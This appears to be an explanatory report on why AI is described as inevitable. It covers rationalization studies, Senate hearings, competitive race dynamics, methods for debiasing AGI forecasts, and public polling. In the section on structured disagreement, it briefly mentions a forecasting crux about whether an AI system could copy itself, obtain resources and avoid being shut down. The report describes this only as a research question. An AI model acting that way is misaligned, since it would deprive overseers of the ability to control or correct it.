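If the results carry over to AI, calling a change "likely" could have the opposite effect on the public from calling it "inevitable". Workers who hear that AI will certainly transform their jobs might resign themselves to it, while those who hear that it probably will, unless Congress acts, might resist. Laurin and colleagues add that some restrictions may be too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalize. Losing a livelihood could be one of these.

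### When a change takes effect

*Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) describes three field studies of what happens when an expected change becomes real. The details in the table come from the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* and Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*.

| Event | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
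| San Francisco's 2014 ban on selling plastic water bottles | 29 residents just before the ban and 50 in the following week | The later group was more favourable to the ban |
| Ontario's 2015 ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios | 127 smokers two days before the ban and 121 two days after | The later group played down how much they had smoked in those places |
| Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017 | 621 Americans, twice before the inauguration and once within three days after it | People were nearly twice as likely to become more positive about Trump as more negative |

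The bottle study is the weakest because it was small and compared different people before and after the ban. The smokers had all answered an earlier survey, so Laurin could see that the later group had changed their accounts of their own past behaviour. The Trump study is stronger because it followed the same people and Laurin had registered the analysis in advance. Even people who thought Trump had performed badly at the inauguration tended to become more favourable, but the last survey came too soon afterwards to show whether the change lasted.

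Laurin concludes that polls taken before a policy starts will overestimate the opposition it will face. The size of the error probably varies by subject. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade*, but that opinion shifted less after the court legalised same-sex marriage.

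All these studies measured how much people liked something or how much it mattered to them. They show what may follow from believing that something is coming, but not why people believe it or whether the belief makes their forecasts worse. Laws and presidencies also begin on a known day, while AI is spreading gradually through many products and may never have a single moment when it becomes the new status quo.

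### The Senate hearings

Legislators who think nobody can slow a technology may not try to. Leach offers a possible example from the US Senate's hearings on AI. In July 2023 Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired them, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcement. Two witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months.

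Leach argues that a belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to think that legislation to slow or meaningfully shape AI would not happen. Blumenthal's words support only the claim that he did not expect a pause, and he was right about that. His comparison of AI to a lawless gold rush is also an argument for having laws, and in September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop the most advanced models.

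Still, Blumenthal could have helped bring about a pause. If many senators would support one but each expects the others to vote against it, nobody will propose it, and their expectations will appear to have been correct.

Leach went through 15 hours of testimony, grouped short passages into themes and presented representative quotations. This can show that witnesses and senators spoke of AI as unstoppable, and what they used the idea to argue for. But Leach does not count the passages, so the analysis cannot show how common such language was compared with statements that Congress could change AI's course. Leach is also openly critical of the industry, and another researcher might have chosen different passages.

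The analysis also cannot show that witnesses changed senators' minds. In Leach's account, the idea of inevitability came from industry representatives, who made up most of the witnesses, and then shaped how senators saw their own role. But Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that there was no way to put the "genie in the bottle", and NVIDIA's William Dally did not use the same image until the third. To find out who influenced whom, researchers would have to compare what senators said before and after hearing particular witnesses.

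Governments can also describe AI as inevitable and still choose different policies. *The Stories We Govern By* describes a 2022 study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four countries presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, but they planned to develop it in different ways. Bareis and Katzenbach argued that once governments have invested based on such promises, the promises can become hard to abandon because governments need the investment to pay off.

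Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Talk of inevitability in 2023 had therefore not kept such proposals out of American politics, though it may have delayed them.

### Acting on a prediction

A prediction can also influence the person it is about. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,305 people, based on a philosophical puzzle called Newcomb's paradox.

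Participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. Participants did not know the prediction, but they knew the contents could no longer change. Taking both boxes therefore paid $1 more than taking only Box B, whatever the system had predicted.

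The "AI" didn't predict anything, but 41% of people in the first experiment gave up the certain dollar, compared with 26% when a random wheel decided what was in Box B. In the second experiment, 42–45% gave it up with AI and 15% with a random process. Naito and Shirado think many people treated their own choice as a sign of what the AI had already predicted. Some philosophers defend this reasoning, so giving up the dollar was not necessarily a mistake.

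The effect also appeared when a human expert made the prediction. In a third experiment, people imagined situations such as a job interview. They made the equivalent choice in 27% of cases when an AI had predicted their behaviour, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when nobody had.

In the last experiment, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result after each one. For about half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, and over time more of them did. For the rest, it always predicted that they would take only Box B, and their behaviour hardly changed. Overall, the AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% even though its predictions stayed the same. Naito and Shirado compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the payoffs explain much of it more simply. When the AI always predicted "both", Box B was always empty, so people who took only Box B earned nothing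 and had good reason to switch.

The experiments are limited evidence about belief in an inevitable AI future. Participants responded to predictions about their own next choice, with a few dollars at stake, not to forecasts about technology. The title's claim that people consider fewer futures is an interpretation, because the experiments mainly recorded what people chose.

### How a forecast about rivals can come true

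The sociologist Robert Merton described self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948. One of his examples was a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will fail and withdraw their money. A forecast about competition in AI could work in a similar way:

1. A developer hears that its rivals will build powerful AI whatever it does.
2. It decides that holding back would only cost it money and influence, so it carries on.
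3. Its rivals see it buying chips and hiring researchers, and become surer that it will build the system.
4. They speed up for the same reason, and the original forecast looks better supported than before.

Amodei's warning that not building AI may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers" is a version of the second step.

The strength of this feedback depends on what a developer would gain by going ahead alone. The table gives invented scores for one of two developers, where a higher score is better for that developer.

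| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Developer builds | 3 | 2 |

If *q* is the chance that the rival builds, the developer can expect these scores:

- holding back: 4 × (1 − *q*) + 0 × *q* = 4 − 4*q*
- building: 3 × (1 − *q*) + 2 × *q* = 3 − *q*

Holding back is better only if *q* is below one third. When *q* is 20%, holding back scores 3.2 and building scores 2.8. When *q* is 50%, holding back scores 2 and building scores 2.5. A forecast that raises *q* from 20% to 50% would therefore lead the developer to build. If the rival reasons the same way, both will build, even though both would have preferred that neither did.

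Now suppose that building alone scores 5 instead of 3. Building is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so the forecast does not affect the choice. This is closer to the competitive pressure Allan Dafoe describes. Developers in this position would need an agreement with penalties to keep them from building.

How closely AI resembles each of these cases depends partly on how dangerous developers think it is. A company that expects to control its system may expect to gain a lot from being the only one to build it, while one that fears losing control has less to gain from being first and so more reason to care whether its rivals will stop.

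Forecasts can also make the outcomes they predict less likely. Amodei called for slower development partly because he thought AI's growing ability to build its successors could outpace people's ability to control it. If governments and companies act on such warnings, a forecast of very rapid progress could help prevent that progress.

### Why a single probability is not enough

When a forecast can influence the event, its readers need to know what it assumes about people's choices. In this invented example, two forecasters give the same overall probability of superintelligence by 2035:

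| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an international agreement to slow AI | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of superintelligence without an agreement | 80% | 72% |
| Chance of superintelligence with an agreement | 30% | 62% |
| Overall chance of superintelligence | 70% | 70% |

Two forecasters may both give a 70% chance, even though forecaster A thinks an agreement would lower it by 50 percentage points and forecaster B thinks by only 10. Someone who sees only the 70% cannot tell whether negotiating is worthwhile.

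Suppose officials read A's 70%, conclude that superintelligence is coming anyway and stop negotiating. If the chance of an agreement falls to 5%, A's overall forecast rises to about 78% (0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 30%), even though there is no new evidence about the technology and the two conditional forecasts have not changed.

Conditional forecasts can be a poor guide to what a policy would do. Governments might sign an agreement only after a serious accident, and the accident itself might slow AI by frightening investors. The chance of superintelligence in worlds with an agreement would then be low partly because of the accident. Forecasters who want to help officials should ask what would happen if governments signed an agreement under present conditions.

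### Sales pitch or real competition?

AI companies have commercial reasons to describe their technology as inevitable. Investors may see less risk in a product that seems certain to succeed, customers may fear being left behind, and legislators may decide that strict rules are pointless. Leach notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman offered senators only two possibilities, both of which involved building the technology: giving society time to adapt to AI as it develops, or building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once.

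Critics make similar complaints about Amodei, who described a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable" in a January 2026 essay (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). Quartz wrote that the essay could also be read as a positioning statement for Anthropic. In September, Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, while preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine but does not think the industry should regulate itself.

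Developers reply that the competition is real, and there is good evidence for this. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's condition for a slowdown, which is that it must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He also says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government help. A company could therefore want everyone to slow down and still be unable to arrange it.

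When chief executives ask for limits on their own products, that seems to count against the theory that their talk of inevitability is marketing. A sceptic could answer that warnings make a product sound powerful, and that strict rules may burden smaller rivals more. But if both "nobody can stop this" and "we must slow this down" count as marketing, the theory can't be tested against what chief executives say.

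Companies' actions against their own interests are better evidence, and so far that evidence is mixed. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Yet Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that major AI companies were still investing heavily in more capable systems.

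The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic and OpenAI may each be right that the other would carry on without it, but each company's growth is part of the pressure on the other. The same is true of countries. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, told Common Dreams that China is also worried about the risks and that giving up on international policy early is a mistake. Chinese state media attacked Amodei's proposal, but partly because they saw it as a way to hold China back through technological barriers, so their reaction is weak evidence about how China would respond to an agreement on other terms.

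### Doubts within the industry

TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that on 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, called it "lazy" to think that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to make it safe. He wanted the whole industry to leave its "default path". The next day he wrote that "this path is not inevitable" and that leadership mattered more than ever, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

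Wang had also written that "Superintelligence is arriving". The two statements are consistent if he meant that superintelligence is close on the industry's present course but that people can still change it. But he did not say what the alternative was. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that the government should force it to.

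People can also have commercial motives for denying inevitability. Wang praised a call by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, for companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of having AI improve itself. Meta was behind Anthropic and OpenAI, so it would probably gain if those companies did this, though that does not make Wang wrong.

Two days after Wang's first post, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described a dispute among staff at the two companies, citing more than two dozen sources. According to Daily Sabah's summary of the report, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use and whether to continue training new ones. Some thought the safety problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.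 Some also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

The report shows that some of the people closest to the technology regard building the next model as a choice, though it does not show how many employees want to stop. Their companies have already made smaller choices of this kind. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic delayed the start of a recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

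Keeping a model internal would not necessarily slow the race, because the company could still use it to develop the next one. Stopping training would slow that company, but employees who favour this have to consider what the other company would do. If staff at each company would stop provided the other did, they face the same choice as the two developers in the first table, and a credible promise could matter more than a new forecast. Amodei's November proposals include a legal limit on how fast AI may improve itself, which *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls a "speed limit". If the government could enforce it, each company would have a reason to expect restraint from the other, but American law alone could not give either the same assurance about China.

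## Which methods help expert forecasters?

Psychologists have developed several methods for making people less sure of an outcome they expect. They have tested most of these methods on students, sports fans and political forecasters, and hardly any on people who forecast AI. Lower confidence does not always improve a forecast, because the forecaster may have been right. Forecasters therefore need to apply the methods as readily to the belief that AGI is far off as to the belief that it is coming soon.

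### Considering the opposite

To consider the opposite, a person asks how they would have judged a piece of evidence if it had pointed the other way. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared this method with asking people to be fair, in two experiments with 150 participants in all. In one, people with strong opinions about the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. Some had instructions to be as fair and unbiased as possible, while others had to ask themselves whether they would have rated each study the same way if its results had supported the other side. In the other experiment, people tested their impression of somebody's personality. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than the request to be fair in both experiments. One likely reason is that people who judge evidence unevenly already think they are being fair.

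A forecaster who reads that AI can now complete tasks twice as long as before could ask how much a report of no improvement would have changed their forecast. If it would have changed little, they are probably giving the reported improvement too much weight.

The method can also reduce the influence of a number someone else has suggested. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked experts to estimate the value of a used car after hearing a suggested price. Those who first listed arguments against that price were less influenced by it. Someone who has just read a scenario set in 2027 could likewise list reasons why 2027 might be wrong before choosing their own date.

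"AGI by 2040" has many alternatives, and it isn't obvious which one a forecaster should consider. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, tested whether it matters which alternative people consider. In their third experiment, 115 baseball followers read about the seven teams in one division of the 1993 season. Most then explained how the Montreal Expos might have finished first, and some of them went on to explain how another team might have. Everyone estimated the chance that the Expos would win.

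| What people explained | Average chance given to the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| Expos win | 69% |
| Expos win, then St. Louis Cardinals win | 45% |
| Expos win, then Chicago Cubs win | 51% |
| Expos win, then a win by another team of their choice | 45% |
| Expos win, then Florida Marlins win | 64% |

Explaining a second winner removed the explanation effect unless that winner was the Marlins, a new team that almost nobody expected to do well. People who explained a Cardinals or Cubs win did not rank that team higher afterwards, but they did rank the Philadelphia Phillies higher, who were leading the division at the time. Considering one plausible rival seems to have reminded them of others.

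A forecaster who tries to explain a future without AGI by imagining an asteroid strike would therefore probably remain as confident as before. A plateau in AI research would be a better choice. A more basic limit is that the method only removed an error the experiment had created. It brought people back to the 46% given by those who had explained nothing, but Hirt and Markman did not show that 46% was accurate.

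Asking people for too many alternative outcomes can increase hindsight bias. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), gave 79 students the description of the war between the British and the Gurkhas that Fischhoff had used. Students who did not know who had won gave each side an average chance of 48%. Those who knew the winner said they would have given that side a 58% chance beforehand, on average. This average was 54% when students first listed two ways the war could have gone differently, which was not significantly lower, and 68% when they had to list ten.

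Students found it hard to think of ten alternative outcomes, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the real outcome had been hard to avoid. They were judging the past, so the result may not carry over to forecasts. But it is a good reason to ask people forecasting AI for two or three serious alternatives instead of ten.

### The premortem

In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein described the procedure in *Performing a project premortem*, a 2007 article for managers. The leader describes the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person privately writes down every reason they can think of. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until all the reasons are listed, and the project manager uses the list to improve the plan. In one of Klein's examples, a participant suggested that a project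 had failed because interest faded when the chief executive retired.

Collins's *The premortem* points out that the evidence for premortems is thin. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. The 1989 experiment he cited found that people gave about 30% more reasons, but nobody checked whether the reasons were any good.

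Later researchers found clearer benefits from premortems. In 2010 Beth Veinott and colleagues asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did. In 2016 researchers gave 101 programme managers and engineers 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new type of fuse. A panel of senior academics judged the results. Teams that held a premortem found more risks that were both original and plausible than teams that brainstormed. They were also better at spotting the risks that had surprised people in the real project on which the exercise was based.

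A premortem may not require a group. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found no significant difference between groups and individuals in how much it reduced confidence, though only 43 students took part.

A premortem can also encourage people to make excuses. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) describes four experiments with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems made people less confident, but more likely to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. People who did a premortem did no more than the other participants to improve their results.

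A forecaster who expects AGI by 2040 could imagine that it is 2041 and AGI has not arrived, then ask why. They would learn more by identifying which of their own assumptions had been wrong than by settling for an easy answer, such as a war over Taiwan. Someone who expects no AGI before 2060 could imagine that it arrived in 2031. None of these experiments shows that the exercise would make either forecast more accurate.

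### Scenarios and unpacking

In scenario exercises, people consider alternatives more fully by developing several detailed futures. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) recommended scenarios and games to help forecasters "imagine the unimaginable". This advice is sensible for finding possibilities that everyone has overlooked, but risky for estimating how likely they are.

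The psychologist Philip Tetlock found this problem in experiments he describes in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Experts worked through detailed scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada. Afterwards they gave higher probabilities to many of the possible futures, so the totals came to more than 100%. The effect was strongest among experts who drew on many different ideas. These experts usually made better forecasts, but they could find something plausible in almost every scenario.

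Tetlock (2015) argues in *Edge Master Class 2015* that people who search for extreme surprises have to stop worrying about false alarms, which is almost the opposite of what good forecasters do. As an example, he gives studies from the 1960s in which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, predicted permanent bases on the Moon and a single cure for cancer but missed the internet and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

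People may also be too ready to accept whatever statement they are asked about. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses 63,130 judgements by 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they gave a statement a 10% chance, and so were 90% sure it was false, it was false 68% of the time. They were too confident in both cases, but more so when they thought a statement was true. If AI forecasters have the same tendency, they could give too high a probability to both "AGI will arrive by 2040" and "AGI will not arrive by 2040".

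An invented example shows how to check for this. An organiser randomly divides AI forecasters into three groups. One group gives AGI by 2040 a 70% chance, or 0.70. Another judges the chance that AGI will *not* arrive by 2040 and gives 0.35. The last group judges four specific ways in which AGI might fail to arrive by then, and its answers add up to 0.55. The two probabilities should sum to 1, but they do not. Rescaling divides the 0.70 by the sum:

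| How the organiser asked about "no AGI by 2040" | Answer | Sum with 0.70 | Rescaled chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a single possibility | 0.35 | 1.05 | 0.70 / 1.05 = 67% |
| As four specific cases | 0.55 | 1.25 | 0.70 / 1.25 = 56% |

The groups are random samples of the same forecasters, so if they are large enough, the wording probably caused the differences in their answers. A journalist could report a 70% chance of AGI from the first group, 65% from the second (1 − 0.35) or 45% from the third (1 − 0.55). Anyone who hears only the 70% should know that the third group's wording would have produced 45%.

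But the organiser still does not know the true probability. Rescaling assumes that the groups exaggerated in the same proportion, and there is no reason to believe this. The 70% might be correct and the other answers too high, or every answer might be badly wrong. Forecasters who gave AGI a 20% chance and no AGI an 80% chance would pass the test and could still be mistaken.

The result also depends on which side the organiser unpacks, as support theory predicts. Suppose a fourth group judges four ways AGI *could* arrive by 2040, and its answers add up to 0.90. Adding the second group's 0.35 gives 1.25 again, but the rescaled chance of AGI is now 72% instead of 56%.

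The four cases must also not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility. If the forecasters count a future with both a war and a chip shortage under both headings, their total will be too high even if each answer is reasonable. If the list leaves out an important obstacle, the total may be too low. The organiser can reduce both problems by asking for the *main* reason AGI does not arrive and adding "any other reason" to the list.

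Unpacking therefore works better as a test than as a correction. Tetlock suggested checking forecasts for consistency when their accuracy cannot be checked, as with very rare events. For example, nobody should give the same probability of being paralysed in a car accident within the next week as within the next year. Tetlock called consistency necessary for accuracy, though the political scientist Robert Axelrod objected that somebody with inconsistent answers could "still be pretty good". Neither suggested that consistency guarantees accuracy.

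### The outside view

A forecaster can look at what happened in similar cases instead of imagining more futures. People who predict how long a project will take often imagine one way it could go and neglect how long similar projects took, as Atance (2001) explains. They tend to finish late. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took 56.

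To take the outside view, a forecaster chooses a group of similar past cases, finds out how often each outcome occurred, then adjusts those frequencies for anything unusual about the present case. Remembering past cases is not enough by itself. Buehler and colleagues found that students who only recalled earlier assignments were still too optimistic about the next one, while those who also had to explain how their past experience applied to it made more realistic predictions.

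A student has written many assignments, but nobody has built AGI before, so it is much harder to choose comparison cases. One crude approach uses a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has failed to happen in *n* attempts, the chance that it will happen at least once in the next *m* attempts is:

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

If each year of AI research counts as one attempt, there have been 70 failed attempts at AGI since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, and 14 more remain until 2040. The rule then gives a 14/85 chance of AGI by 2040, or about 16%. But a forecaster could reasonably start in 2012, when large neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, because earlier researchers had far too little computing power. That leaves only 14 failed attempts, and the rule gives 14/29, or about 48%. Counting attempts by computing power instead of years would raise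 the estimate further if computing power keeps growing quickly.

Other comparisons lead to different forecasts. Nuclear fusion and cures for cancer have taken much longer than many experts predicted, whereas AI has mastered many recent tests sooner than forecasters expected. Economic changes as large as the industrial revolution have happened only once or twice in history. A forecaster who already has an opinion can easily find a group of cases that supports it.

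A more honest method would be to calculate a separate starting point from each of several groups of cases, publish them all and explain why some deserve more weight. Forecasters would still rely on judgement, but other people could see where they used it. There is no good evidence about which comparison cases produce the most accurate forecasts of AGI.

### Training and scored feedback

The best evidence that a method can improve real forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence agency between 2011 and 2015. Its organisers, including Tetlock, randomly assigned some volunteers to a course that taught them to look for comparison cases, combine estimates and watch for common errors. The course took about an hour and improved accuracy by about 10%, according to Tetlock.

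The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question can be written as:

(probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The score penalizes overconfidence heavily. The officials who gave statements a 90% chance when only 57% were true averaged about 0.35 on those statements, which is worse than they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

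Tetlock thinks practice matters more than training in the long run, and compares forecasting to riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a physics lecture. Practice works best when forecasters quickly learn whether they were right. The project's best forecasters, the superforecasters, were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary participants were 80 days ahead. But in Tetlock's earlier research, experts found it very hard to do much better than chance on questions five years ahead, a much shorter horizon than that of forecasts of AGI by 2040.

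Shorter courses have had mixed results:

- *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* reports that two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence.
- Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice studied 153 business students who made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of training modestly reduced their overconfidence and made them more accurate.
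- Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, gave some people a score after every answer and told them regularly whether they were overconfident or underconfident. Their calibration did not improve.

Some courses may work simply because people learn to make every answer less extreme. Of the officials, 96% would have scored better if they had been less certain on every question. But this would lower the scores of forecasters who are already too cautious. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that the analysts were underconfident.

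Being less certain can mean giving an AI achievement a higher probability. The superforecasters who were nearly certain that AI would not win Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 would have done better with a higher, less extreme probability. Their mistake also shows that skill in political forecasting doesn't guarantee good forecasts about AI.

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) compared forecasts with results across 100 research projects. Experts in a field were no more accurate than other forecasters, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. If the same is true of AI forecasts, an expert's confidence is a poor reason to give their date for AGI more weight.

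Nobody can score a forecast for 2040 yet. *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes a substitute called reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters try to predict each other's judgements. This gives them an immediate score and a reason to consider what other well-informed people think. But if they all share a mistaken belief about AI, they will score well by repeating it.

### Conditional trees

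Forecasters can learn sooner whether their long-term views are wrong by identifying earlier events that would change their minds. A conditional tree is a set of such events, linked to one distant question. The Forecasting Research Institute developed the method in a study of AI risk that ran from May 2022 to October 2023. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the study's distant question was whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

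In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 AI experts and a few superforecasters what they would need to see to change their estimates substantially. The interviews produced 75 new questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely the event in each question was, and what their forecast on the distant question would be if the event did or did not happen.

The same method would work for AGI. In this invented example, a forecaster gives AGI by 2040 a 70% chance and considers two possible events, each with a 50% chance of happening by 2028:

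| Event by 2028 | Chance of AGI by 2040 if it happens | Chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| AI invents a training method better than any devised by people | 85% | 55% |
| An AI company doubles its revenue | 71% | 69% |

The training method is worth watching because it will move the forecast up or down by 15 percentage points. The revenue figure will hardly change the forecast. Each event is as likely to happen as not, so the two estimates in each row must average to the overall forecast of 70%.

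In the study, questions from the interviews that would be settled by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from existing forecasting websites. This is one of the few results in the field that comes from AI questions. However, McCaslin and colleagues measured how much the superforecasters *expected* to change their minds. People may not react to an event as they expected, and the study could not show whether the superforecasters' new forecasts would be more accurate.

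### Structured disagreement

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes another of the institute's projects, which brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The concerned group, all AI specialists, gave a median estimate of 20% for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave a median of 0.12%. Both groups read and discussed each other's arguments, then looked for "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds the most.

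Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best cruxes was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the groups, about 20 percentage points, by only about one point.

The project was more successful at showing what the groups disagreed about. Theoretical arguments did not usually persuade the sceptics, but they said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. The concerned group cared most about whether research on controlling AI succeeds. The groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% for severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. Their disagreement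 was therefore more about how soon AI could do great harm than about whether it ever would.

This kind of exchange can fail if people divide up the problem differently. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* argues that people often disagree because they see the world differently, so a list of shared questions may miss the real cause of their disagreement. One remedy is to put one's own probabilities into the other person's whole model. If a sceptic does this with a believer's model of AI progress and still gets a late date, the two disagree about the numbers. If the sceptic gets an early date but doesn't believe it, the sceptic probably thinks the model leaves something out.

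### A short protocol

Forecasters could combine these methods in the following way:

1. **Define the event.** Say what counts as AGI, who will decide and by what date. AI Impacts' questions about tasks and occupations showed how much definitions can matter, but surveys have not tested whether a stricter definition makes forecasts more accurate.

2. **Ask for its complement.** Ask a separate, randomly chosen group for the chance that the event will *not* happen by that date. Tetlock and Lebow used a similar check with experts on the Cuban missile crisis, but no known study has used it for AGI dates.

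3. **List several routes and obstacles.** Choose two or three plausible cases on each side, add "any other", and start from more than one set of comparison cases. Hirt and Markman tested the value of a plausible alternative on baseball, and Buehler and colleagues tested the use of past experience on student assignments. Neither method has a comparable test on AGI.

4. **State the conditions.** Give separate forecasts for cases such as an enforced treaty, a chip shortage or continued growth in spending, and check that they average to the overall forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested conditional questions on AI risk. It found that they could identify informative events and sources of disagreement, but not yet that they improve accuracy.

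5. **Record dates and score.** Publish each forecast with the date it was made, keep the old versions, and add questions that will have answers within a year or two. The Good Judgment Project showed that trained forecasters can do better on political questions. Researchers have scored short-term AI forecasts too, but they have not shown that the scores help people make better forecasts of AGI.

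## What changes the public's sense that AI cannot be steered?

Most Americans expect companies to build very advanced AI, and most feel they have little control over AI in their own lives. Pollsters have rarely asked directly about a separate belief, that nobody can steer AI. Researchers have found messages that make AI seem more dependent on people, but the effects are small and some of the messages rest on claims that experts dispute.

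### What the polls measure

The closest question comes from a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 75% expected somebody to develop "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled experts across a wide range of tasks, while 15% thought something would prevent it. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67% and 23%. Technical obstacles could prevent development as well as government, so even people who expected it to be prevented did not necessarily believe that human choices would prevent it.

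To measure belief in inevitability, a pollster would have to ask something like "If most governments agreed to prevent superhuman AI, would somebody develop it anyway?"

Before answering, people read that several companies were working on expert-level AI and that many researchers believed superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks. Reading this may also have raised the figures. The survey's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for limits on AI.

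Many people who expected advanced AI still wanted to control it. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of respondents supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. Given the share who expected expert-level AI, at least 39% of respondents must have both expected it and supported a pause.

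Other polls measure how much personal control people feel they have over AI. In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 adults how much say they thought they had over whether AI plays a part in their own lives. Forty per cent answered "not too much" and 17% "none", almost the same as a year earlier. The share who wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives rose from 55% to 61%. A person can have no say in whether an employer uses AI and still think that Congress could regulate it. Knowing little about AI does not fully explain feeling powerless either, since Pew Research Center's *Artificial intelligence in daily life* (2025) found that few AI experts felt they had much control.

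Confidence in government is a closer measure of whether people think AI can be steered. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Fox News poll in which 36% were confident that the federal government could properly regulate AI, down from 39% in 2023. Sampling error could explain a change that small. People who lack this confidence may doubt the government's competence without thinking that nobody can control AI.

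In a YouGov poll from October 2025, reported in Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, 63% of respondents said it was likely that humans will be unable to control AI, and 61% said it was likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence". At least 24% must have called both likely. The two views are not strictly contradictory, but some respondents may have meant only that each could happen, so single percentages need to be interpreted with care.

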